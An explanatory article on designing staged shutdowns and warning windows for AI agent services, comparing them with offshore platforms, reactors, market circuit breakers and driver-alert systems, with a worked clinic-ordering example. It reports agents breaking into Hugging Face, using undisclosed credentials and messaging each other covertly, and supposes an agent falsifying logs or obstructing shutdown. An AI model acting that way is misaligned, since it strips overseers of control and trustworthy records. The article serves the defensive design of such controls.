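# Staged shutdown and warning windows for successive AI systems

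## What is a staged shutdown, and why might an AI system need one?

A staged shutdown takes an AI system out of service in steps, beginning with limits on what it can do and ending with switching it off. A *warning window* separates each step from the next, giving people a fixed time to investigate, object or prepare.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an AI agent service, meaning a language model joined to software that lets it act, and two hundred clinics use it to order and pay for medical supplies. At 2 p.m. a monitoring program detects that one agent has tried to open an account with a payment firm unrelated to its task. Within seconds, the software withdraws the agents' permission to spend money or reach outside websites. A stop like this, which needs no human decision, is a *trip*. The engineer on duty receives a page and has until 3 p.m. to establish that this is a *false alarm*,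 a warning about behaviour that turns out to be harmless. She cannot tell from the logs, so at 2.30 she calls the head of operations, who cannot tell either. Her call is an *escalation*, which is a move to people with more authority, or to a more drastic step, because the earlier step did not settle the matter. At 3 p.m. nobody has cleared the alarm, so the service shuts down. It does so under the *default on expiry*, a rule the company set months earlier for what should happen if the hour ran out without a decision.

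During the shutdown, the software finishes or cancels half-complete orders and queued payments to reach a *safe state*, in which people can leave the system without its causing harm. The clinics are the service's *dependents*, the people, services and machines that rely on it. They switch to a *fallback*, in this case an older ordering program and a telephone line. The agents stay off until the company has met its *restart criteria*, conditions it set in advance, such as an explanation of the attempted account. Whether an hour was a sensible length depends on the *time to harm*, the time from the start of dangerous behaviour to damage that nobody can undo. If an agent could have emptied the clinics' accounts in ten minutes, the hour would have been too long to protect anyone without the trip at its start.

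OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted a similar rule for its own research in August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still do the pausing, but the company's end goal for severe cases, according to The Next Web (2026), is a fully autonomous shutdown, which would be a trip.

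Such procedures became a practical matter in 2026. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models from every user. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. A bill before Congress at the time would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?*.

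### Why there is no single plug

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects to the vocabulary of the kill switch because it implies that stopping a machine is a single, decisive act. That is true of an escalator, but cutting the power to a chemical reactor full of hot, pressurised material can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, and halting one train affects all the trains around it. Stopping an AI agent raises both problems at once.

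Shutting down an AI system takes time partly because many copies of the model run at once. A model is a large file of numbers, which a provider loads onto many servers to serve many people, and even a company that controls all those servers needs time to reach them. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news report, describes this delay in Control Room, the central service OpenAI uses to halt jobs across its research infrastructure. Monitoring software sends Control Room the number of a suspect job, and Control Room records the job as stopped. The software that runs the model needs permission from Control Room to handle a request, and Control Room refuses permission for stopped jobs. But there are too many requests to check each one separately, so the system stores earlier permissions for a while, and a stopped job can keep generating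 for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

Copies outside the company's reach are harder to shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward in technical terms, provided the systems remain inside data centres. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off means unplugging a cable, but that a global one is almost impossible. Shutdown therefore depends heavily on knowing where the system is. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

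Another question is what to stop. A model only produces output. If someone asks it to send an email, Perez explains, it emits a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends the email. Revoking that program's password or cutting its connection keeps the email from being sent, whatever the model produces. This is encouraging, because the program is ordinary software that ordinary measures can stop. The law professor Thinh Nguyen draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same separation. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a USA TODAY explainer, he says that the program around the model, which engineers call a harness, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, can sit anywhere online, and can switch to another company's model if the first becomes unavailable. He argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop.

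That seems too strong for most cases, because a harness that does damage usually needs accounts, and somebody controls those accounts. But this control is weaker than one would like. Colgan and colleagues note that agents under test have already acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Even if every copy of the system stops, the effects of its earlier actions remain. Trades have gone through, messages have gone out, and other software may have acted on them. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computation and so takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity returns only over days. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also observe that one consequential action could start a chain of failures that continues through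 existing dependencies with no AI still running. Engineers call this a *cascade failure*, which spreads because the loss of one part overloads or disables others.

A shutdown can itself cause a cascade of failures. Cutting off a data centre to stop a rogue agent also ends all the other work there, and Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt business workflows overnight. Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. For this reason, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets a design requirement that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown.

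### Stopping too late and stopping needlessly

Even with an escalator, people can fail to stop it when they should or stop it when they shouldn't, and Perez gives a real example of each error. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority worried about the opposite error. At first it did not publicise its stop buttons, because pranksters might press them and an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

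The record so far suggests that AI systems tend to be stopped too late, or not at all. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Because the database records harms, it contains few needless stops and cannot show how common they are. And in some of the incidents where the system kept running, stopping it could not have helped.

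Needless stops are also hard to count because a stop that prevented a disaster looks the same afterwards as one that prevented nothing. In the June withdrawal, for example, the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method, and both sides could read that outcome as proof that they had been right.

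The two errors also harm different people. An operator who stops needlessly loses customers the same day, while much of the damage from a late stop may be to strangers. Vermeer argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that operators who are not liable for failing to use a kill switch might never find it rational to use one.

A longer warning window gives people a better chance of clearing a false alarm, but it also leaves a system that may be dangerous running for longer. The total delay also includes the time needed to detect the behaviour before the window starts and the time the stop takes to work after it ends. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires detection and intervention together to be faster than the AI system's own safety-relevant actions, so the total delay must be shorter than the time the system would take to cause harm.

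According to its published figures, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces something concerning, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a real problem. Up to an hour can therefore pass even when everyone meets the target. CNews takes up a fair question from the news site The Register about how much damage a rogue agent could do in Control Room's 35 seconds, but the hour before those seconds deserves more attention.

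Two design choices make this trade-off less severe. One is to restrict first and investigate afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can take effect at a warning sign, before anyone understands the cause. In the clinics' case, the agents lost their spending rights within seconds, but the clinics could still look up their orders while the engineer worked. This probably lengthened the time to harm considerably. Restricting first helps only if the restriction blocks the route the harm would take, and at 2 p.m. nobody knew for certain that it did.

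The other choice is what the system does by default when the warning window expires without a reply. If it keeps running, a page that goes unanswered at night delays the shutdown, whereas shutting down by default causes at worst an unnecessary stop. The riders in Somerville are a reason to plan for silence.

### Whom to warn

So far, "warning" has meant a message to supervisors that something is wrong. Its purpose is to help them decide what to do, so it should go out immediately with evidence, and the period that follows lasts minutes or hours.

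Dependents need a different message. They need to know that a service they use will stop, early enough to move their work elsewhere. Providers give such notice for planned retirements. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that providers can apply to models in use, reports that OpenAI announces a model's retirement in advance, by email and on a public page, with a documented transition period. Emergencies do not allow that much notice. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that on 12 June the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take its two models down. A formal letter followed at about 5.30, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, the publicly available model. Anthropic had about nine hours' warning, and its customers can hardly have had more.

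The AI system may also receive notice, by design or by accident. Notice is useful because an agent halfway through a task can finish a transaction, record where it stopped and hand over its work, and seconds or minutes may be enough for that. But a capable agent could use the same time to obstruct the shutdown. Agents have also complied too readily. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger set his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, erased its files and gave him administrator rights. The software therefore needs to be able to verify who sent a shutdown notice.

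These warnings can conflict. The clinics would like a month's notice, but a system that may do irreversible damage this afternoon cannot run for another month. Notice to the clinics might also reach the agents, which read the clinics' mail. The warning to supervisors depends on accurate records, and these can be falsified. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent feeds its operators false logs for weeks, so their monitoring shows nothing. Part of the conflict goes away if dependents get their warning before any alarm, as a standing condition of the service. A clinic that knows from the first day that the agents may vanish within the hour can keep its telephone line staffed. However, it will have to pay for that line even in months when nothing happens, and smaller organisations will be tempted to do without one.

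### What takes over afterwards

The orders still have to go out at 3.01 p.m., so after every shutdown the work passes to people, simpler software, an older model or a newer one. Nguyen compares the model to an actor in a play, with an understudy ready to go on. Over the years this produces *successive deployments*, AI systems that each replace or build on the last.

The fallback system may have the same fault as the one it replaces. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems which share models, data, instructions or operating conditions may produce correlated errors, and that a fallback must be sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several systems or safeguards fail for one shared reason. If the clinics' fallback were last year's version of the same model, with the same training and payment permissions, the company would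 have spent an hour deciding to stop one system without considering whether to start the other. Restart criteria usually address the system that stopped. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, for instance, would bar a system that has caused losses under inadequate safeguards from resuming until people have validated those safeguards against the capabilities it has shown. The replacement needs the same check before it takes over the clinics' accounts.

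## What steps can come before a full stop?

Offshore oil and gas platforms have used staged shutdowns for decades. A platform handles flammable gas at high pressure near its crew's living quarters, so it must be able to stop quickly. But a complete stop closes every well and cuts most of the electric power, and restarting has its own risks. Engineers therefore divide the shutdown into levels, each of which stops or isolates more of the platform than the level below it.

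### The levels on an offshore platform

Companies number these levels differently. *Shutdown Level Hierarchy & Shutdown Philosophy*, a guide for control engineers, gives a general pattern of seven levels, from Level 6, which stops one machine, to Level 0, at which the crew abandons the platform.

A typical trigger for Level 6 is an overheated pump bearing, and only the pump stops. Level 5 stops a process train, one of several parallel lines of equipment. Level 4 stops a whole process unit, for instance when the liquid in a separator rises high enough that it could spill into the gas compressors. Level 3 stops all processing, often because the plant has lost something every unit shares, such as the compressed air that drives its valves. At all four levels, the oil and gas normally stay inside the pipes, and the crew keeps its light and power.

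Level 2 is an emergency shutdown of one unit, and Level 1 is an emergency shutdown of the whole plant. A detector that has found gas or fire usually triggers them, and the aim is now to limit how much can burn. *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*, a rule from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, requires valves that stop the flow to and from the wells and the facility, and that divide the facility into separate fire areas. The accompanying guidance lists safety valves below the surface in the wells, valves at the wellheads, valves that close off the pipelines, and partitioning valves inside the processing plant. Once these close, a fire can burn only the contents of its own section. Designers should assume an unfavourable combination of heat, fire size and duration when deciding how many sections a plant needs. At Level 1 the plant also gets rid of the gas left in its vessels, usually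 by burning it at the flare.

Level 0 is normally a human decision. Someone in charge presses a button, the alarm sounds and the crew goes to the lifeboats.

Several of these steps run on timers. Valves in a well often close one after another, so that the deepest does not have to shut against the full flow. Gas release is commonly designed to bring a vessel down to half its design pressure in about 15 minutes. When a crew abandons the platform, batteries typically keep the lights and loudspeakers running for a set time before disconnecting. These delays give a valve time to close or a person time to reach a boat. They are not warning windows, because nobody uses them to investigate or object. People can press the button for a more drastic level at any point, but the automatic sequence continues without their approval.

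A platform does not have to go through its shutdown levels in order. A gas detector can start an emergency shutdown directly, and a higher level normally triggers the lower levels that belong to it. Havtil requires a simple and clear command structure, which its guidance explains as a clear statement of how signals flow and which commands override others. Havtil refers designers to Standards Norway's *NORSOK S-001:2020* (2020) for the details of manual activation. This standard covers the physical safety of offshore installations and has a corrected edition from 2021.

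### Why a nuclear reactor has one fast stop

A reactor's protection system has one response to a dangerous reading, a trip, also called a scram. In the most common type of power reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the protection system cuts their current, the rods fall and end the chain reaction within a few seconds. Many conditions can cause a trip, including excessive power and falling coolant pressure. The reactor has several sensors for each condition, and often two of four must agree, so one broken sensor can't cause a trip or prevent one.

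A reactor's ordinary control system can reduce power without a full shutdown when a pump fails, and operators can also reduce it by hand. But the protection system has to work even if these measures don't, and it can only shut the reactor down completely.

A single stop suits a reactor because the power can rise dangerously within seconds and inserting the rods lowers it whatever the cause, so nobody has to find the fault first. On a platform, the right action depends on where the gas is. Closing one section may be enough, and cutting all power could disable equipment the crew needs.

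A designer has reason to choose several shutdown levels when a partial stop removes the danger, sensors can identify the faulty part, and a full stop would do serious harm. Grid operators apply the same reasoning when they disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied. If harm would occur before the fault could be diagnosed, or if the same action is right for every fault, a single trip is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

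Even a trip is only the first step in making a reactor safe. The radioactive material in the core still produces about 6 per cent of the reactor's full-power heat output just after the chain reaction ends, and more than 1 per cent an hour later. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors tripped when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and three cores melted.

An AI agent service partly resembles both, since an agent's ability to send money calls for a trip but its ability to look up an old order does not.

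### Rules for a stop that works

Designers need to define the safe state before they can design a way to reach it. For a platform, it is roughly closed wells, isolated sections and low pressure. For the clinics' ordering agents, it requires finishing or cancelling open orders and giving people a list of every payment still on its way. "Switched off" would be a poor definition, because a service can be off while a duplicate order for insulin is waiting at the supplier.

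The sensors and circuits that stop a system must also be independent of it. Havtil requires the emergency shutdown system to work independently of other systems, and the guidance allows connections only where faults elsewhere cannot impair the shutdown system. Havtil also goes further than most software designs by requiring that people in the control centre be able to bring the facility to a safe condition without using the programmable parts of the shutdown system. A direct circuit lets them do this even if the shutdown system's computers have failed or been programmed wrongly.

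For an AI service, independence means that the agents cannot alter the monitoring program, the logs or the stop command, and that the stop works without the model's cooperation. Telling an agent to stop is not independent, because the agent has to carry out the instruction. The closest equivalent to the direct circuit may be a phone call to the bank, which can freeze an account even if every computer at the company is giving false information. A second AI model used as a monitor is less independent if it shares the agents' training.

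A shutdown system should default to the safe state when it breaks. In many emergency valves, hydraulic pressure holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it if the pressure fails. Software can work the same way if an agent's permission to act lapses after a few minutes unless a separate service renews it. If that service crashes, the agents lose their permissions. If agents instead keep their permissions until a message revokes them, shutdown depends on that message arriving. Permissions that lapse do cause more needless stops, because faults in the renewal service also interrupt the agents' work.

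A stop should stay on until somebody deliberately resets it. In US nuclear practice, a protective action must run to completion once it begins, and operators must take a separate action to return the reactor to operation. Without such a rule, a reactor that shut down because a leak lowered its pressure could restart when the pressure recovered, even though the leak remained. AI services are prone to this fault because ordinary cloud software restarts programs that have stopped. That is useful after a crash, but after a shutdown it would restart the agents within seconds. The stop therefore has to apply to the restarting software as well.

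All of this needs testing, because a shutdown valve that stands open for years may seize without anyone noticing. Operators of British platforms must report failures of the valves that isolate a platform from its pipelines. Goff's preliminary survey of those reports, *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, found about 180 failures in seven years, or roughly one every two weeks. The count includes failures found in tests, which are meant to find them, and it does not give a failure rate without the number of valves. It does show that legally requiring a valve does not guarantee that the valve will close.

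Reliability engineers estimate the value of testing with a simple approximation. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate *λ* per year, and engineers find and repair them with a test every *T* years, the average chance that the device is broken when needed is about *λT*/2. A valve that develops a hidden fault once in fifty years (*λ* = 0.02) will fail about 1 per cent of the times it is needed if it is tested yearly, and about 5 per cent if it is tested every five years. The formula fits software badly because software faults tend to arrive with changes. A company that alters its agents every week should test the stop after each alteration, however recently it last did so.

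Test results can also trigger action in stages. *Riser emergency shut down valve (ESDV) leakage assessment*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, suggests investigating a valve at about 25 per cent of the maximum acceptable leakage and repairing it at about 50 per cent, so that the valve gets attention while it still works.

Testing also has to cover the shared parts. In February 1983, at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two circuit breakers should have released the control rods after an automatic shutdown signal, but neither opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The same fault had occurred three days earlier, but nobody had recognised it. Salem is a clear case of common-cause failure, in which the same poor maintenance disabled both breakers, so having two offered little protection.

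Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a *stand-down drill* before an AI agent receives any access to systems. The organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have no access left and are no longer doing anything. It runs the drill with the agents working as a team. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages, and a test of one agent at a time would probably have missed that.

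### Stages that everyone can see coming

People, unlike oil and gas, respond to the news that a shutoff is coming. The best-known case is the stock market *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts all trading after prices fall by a set amount.

In the United States the thresholds are falls in the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, from its closing value the day before. A fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3.25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. These halts are closer to warning windows than a platform's timers are, because they are meant to let people find out what is happening and reconsider. Trading resumes by default when a halt expires, which makes sense for a market, because the halt itself prevents people from selling what they need to sell.

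The Level 1 halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. The index never reached Level 2, although it closed almost 12 per cent down on the 16th.

Critics worry that a known threshold for halting trading may pull the price towards it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. An investor who expects a halt after a 7 per cent fall has a reason to sell at 6 per cent, while selling is still possible, and this selling helps to bring about the halt. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed in a theoretical model that traders may bring their trades forward for this reason and so make prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, similarly found that having a threshold raises the chance that the price reaches it.

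In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day, and again on 7 January, when there were only a couple of minutes of trading between the end of the first halt and the closure. The regulator then suspended the scheme. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so the first halt gave traders reason to expect that they would soon be unable to sell for the rest of the day.

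Other evidence is weaker or points the other way. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied minute-by-minute prices in Taiwan, where no share could move more than 7 per cent in a day. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but there was little sign of a similar effect at the lower limit, where one would expect panic. A working group of the US exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were assessing their own rule, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush. It is also hard to tell whether traders sold because of a threshold or because of the news already driving prices towards it.

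The magnet effect is probably real under some conditions and small in the American design. A staged shutdown should leave enough distance between a mild step and a drastic one that the first does not set off a rush before the second. If clinics learned that a limit on orders usually came an hour before a shutdown, they would order a month's supplies in that hour. To prevent this, a limit on the number of orders would also have to limit their size.

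### A ladder for an AI service

The idea of graded restrictions for AI models already in use owes much to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. *Deployment corrections* addresses dangers that testing before release missed, or that appeared later because users found new ways to extend a model. It proposes five groups of measures: limits on users, on frequency of use, on capabilities or features, and on kinds of use, and finally shutdown. Developers can combine these measures, so putting them in a fixed order is a further design decision. The scheme requires the developer to keep control of access to the model, and most of the restrictions are unenforceable if anyone can download it.

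The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions. The advice takes the perspective of an organisation running agents, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It focuses mainly on what an agent can access. This fills a gap in the 2023 list, which limits the tools a model may use but doesn't cover the passwords and keys it holds.

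To compare the steps, suppose one of the clinics' agents sent $4,000 to an unfamiliar firm at 1.58 p.m. and told the bank to send another $4,000 at 6 p.m.

The provider can **slow use** by capping the number of requests or actions per hour. This reduces harm that depends on volume, such as a flood of misinformation, and leaves every user with a working service. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Some of these agents then run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and the company restores the limit for everybody except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. A cap does not prevent harm that takes only one action, and an agent limited to ten payments an hour can still make the two that matter here.

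**Fewer users.** The provider can block particular users or, if it cannot tell who is responsible, admit only those on an approved list. This step is attractive where a hospital or power company depends on the service, because approved users keep their access. However, attackers could break into approved users' accounts. In another of their scenarios, a company whose filters are failing considers keeping its approved customers but withdraws the model altogether because of this risk. If the model itself behaves dangerously, having fewer users gives it fewer occasions to do so, but every remaining agent has the same fault. Blocking the clinic whose agent sent the money would not stop the six o'clock payment, since the bank already has the instruction.

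**Capabilities or tools removed.** Options range from filtering dangerous outputs to stopping an agent from browsing the web, calling other programs or setting itself new goals. Some of these restrictions are more reliable than others. Further training may steer a model away from an ability without removing it, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a payment program can refuse every request the agent makes. A useful middle option is to let agents prepare actions that a person must approve. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* explains that the NCSC distinguishes this arrangement, with a *human in the loop*, from one in which people only watch and can intervene. The clinics would keep their draft orders and stock lists, but the agents could not make a third payment. However, if the same tool sends and cancels payments, removing it also removes the quickest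 way to cancel the payment due at six. Designers should separate the two functions or make sure that a person can cancel payments.

Before a full stop, an operator can cut off an agent's network access and credentials. Credentials, including passwords, digital keys and logged-in sessions, prove to other systems that the agent is allowed in. The NCSC counts all of them in an agent's "blast radius", the range of things it could damage. It advises using credentials that expire quickly and giving each agent its own identity, which lets an operator shut out one agent without shutting out the rest. It also recommends blocking all network connections except those expressly allowed. An organisation that has followed this advice has a short list of connections to close in an emergency. Otherwise, staff must first find out what the agent could reach.

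Cutting an agent's access ends most of its influence on the outside world, while the model can keep running and people can still examine it. The cut may be incomplete, because changing a password may leave an open session working and the agent may hold credentials that nobody listed. Operators can also lose their monitoring if it uses the same connection, so the logs need a separate one. Turner reports that the NCSC wants these logs protected against alteration where possible. A bank payment already scheduled for six will still go out, because the instruction was valid when the bank received it.

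**Full shutdown.** The NCSC advises that organisations "should always be able to ‘pull the plug’", and adds that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough. Operators may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the servers where the model runs. A staged shutdown is compatible with this advice as long as people can skip straight to the full stop, as they can on a platform.

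O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" to cover several different measures. A company can withdraw a model from the market, along with earlier versions that might share the fault. It can also disconnect the power, forbid the model's return until independent reviewers agree, or destroy the model and its data. A company can reverse a withdrawal quickly, but destruction is permanent and may remove the evidence of what went wrong, so it should come after the investigation.

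Shutting down the agents doesn't reverse or cancel their payments. The first $4,000 has gone, and only the bank or the recipient can return it. The second payment will go out unless a person cancels it before six, and the agent that had a record of it is no longer running. The list of pending payments therefore has to be kept outside the agents, and the shutdown procedure has to assign someone to go through it.

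Developers have reasons to avoid a full shutdown. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few users depended on either one yet, and they fear that companies will hesitate longer once customers have built products on a model. The best argument for milder steps is that they make it easier to act early on weak evidence. But a reluctant company can also use them as a substitute for shutting down. A time limit on each step reduces that temptation, as does a contract that tells customers in advance which restrictions the provider may impose.

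Some of these steps should be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers when failures develop quickly or a company has committed to a threshold, and manual ones when monitoring might miss the problem or the decision needs careful thought. Cutting credentials suits automation because it works quickly and is easy to undo. NCSC technology chief Ollie Whitehouse warned in August that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. A person who reads an alarm at 2.20 p.m. is too late to prevent payments made at 2 p.m.

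The table below applies this to the clinics' ordering service. The triggers and times are illustrative, and a service that can do harm faster would need shorter times. An alarm can start any step directly, and each step keeps the restrictions of the steps above it.

| Step | Trigger | Action | Warning window | Default on expiry | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower use | Orders at three times the normal rate, with no other sign of trouble | Cap the number and value of orders per hour | 24 hours | The cap stays, and the case goes to the head of operations | Engineer on duty |
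| Fewer users | Suspicious orders from several clinics' accounts | Serve only clinics whose accounts staff have checked | 4 hours | Remove tools | Engineer on duty, with the security lead |
| Tools removed | An agent repeatedly attempts actions outside its task | Agents draft orders, and people approve and send them | 2 hours | Cut network access and credentials | Head of operations |
| Network access and credentials cut | An agent tries to open an outside account or uses an unknown credential, or monitoring fails | Trip: revoke keys, end sessions and block outside connections; staff review pending payments | 1 hour | Full shutdown | Head of operations and security lead together |
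| Full shutdown | The previous window expires, or a person orders a stop | Halt every copy, block automatic restarts, preserve the logs and switch clinics to the fallback | None | The service stays off | Chief executive, once the service meets the restart criteria |

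## How much can people do with a few minutes' or hours' warning?

The clinics' engineer has an hour to find out whether an alarm is false. Whether that is enough depends on what she has to do. Railways, car regulators and nuclear regulators have had to decide how much time to give operators. The times range from a few seconds to half an hour, mostly because the tasks differ. A train driver only has to show that he is awake, a motorist has to take back the steering wheel, and a reactor crew has to work out what has gone wrong.

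### Trains that check for a driver

A *vigilance device* stops a train whose driver has fainted or fallen asleep. The German version, the Sifa, has a pedal that the driver holds down and must briefly release at least every 30 seconds. If he fails to, a light comes on. A buzzer follows 2.5 seconds later, and after another 2.5 seconds the train brakes.

EU law leaves designers more freedom. The April 2025 version of the rule for locomotives and passenger trains (EUR-Lex, 2025) requires equipment that monitors whether the driver is using the controls. If he does nothing for a set time, which a workshop can adjust between 5 and 60 seconds, the train must stop itself. It has to warn him first, but the rule doesn't require a light before a sound. Holding one control down for too long also counts as inactivity, so a driver can't get around the check by wedging the pedal down. If the ordinary brake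 fails to apply, the emergency brake must apply instead.

American locomotives carry an *alerter*, which *49 CFR 229*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines as a device that gives a sequence of audible and visual alarms and then brakes. Since 2012, the code has set the length of the cycle in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take 10 seconds. That makes 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph, and in both cases the train covers about two-thirds of a mile. In effect, the rule limits how far a train may run without a response from its driver. The code's *Alerters* section also requires a test before a locomotive leaves its starting terminal, in which the cycle runs out and the brakes apply.

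A driver can reset the device and still miss a red signal. Similarly, an engineer can tap "acknowledge" on her phone at three in the morning without taking in the alert, so an acknowledgement alone should never cancel a shutdown.

Some locomotives in the EU receive a signal when a freight wagon has derailed or is about to. The driver then has about 10 seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the train brakes automatically. The EU text on EUR-Lex allows the driver to override the braking, presumably because a tunnel or a bridge can be a worse place to stop.

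### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and their distance without the driver's help, at up to 130 km/h. It applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. The driver may use the car's screen for other things, but must be available to take over. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over.

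In the version that took effect in January 2023, the car turns off the entertainment on its screen and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre* no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds and needs at least another 160 metres to stop at that rate.

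The warning can be shorter or longer than 10 seconds. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the transition demand early enough to stop in time even if the driver doesn't respond. The car also checks that the driver is available before he has to take over, using signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't confirmed at least two kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds, it warns him. If he doesn't react suitably within 15 more seconds, it issues the transition demand. A company running AI agents could similarly call the engineer on duty at the start of each night shift to check that she answers.

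During a demand to take over, gripping the wheel returns control to the driver only if the car confirms that he is attentive, for instance because he is looking at the road. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system stays off until the driver restarts the engine.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take back control from an automated car, nearly all of them done in driving simulators. The studies gave 520 average times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, measured from the takeover request or hazard to the driver's first intervention. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They reacted more slowly when they had a device in their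 hands or their eyes on another task. Age made no consistent difference.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives the mean takeover time across those conditions as 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79. Ten seconds is well above that mean, but the mean hides the slowest drivers, who matter most. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the meta-analysis's researchers, warned in their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A driver can also brake within two seconds and only then notice the lorry behind, and Martens and Zhang pointed out that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over but not how well they did it.

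Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers and calculate a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so we can learn little from this figure about how quickly an owner would take over after watching a film for half an hour.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds available. In the slowest experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average, though they could surely have acted sooner. Extra time improves the takeover up to a point, but beyond that it adds little safety, and Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. A company that gives its engineers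 an hour in every drill will therefore learn very little about how fast they could act with less time.

### Half an hour without the operator

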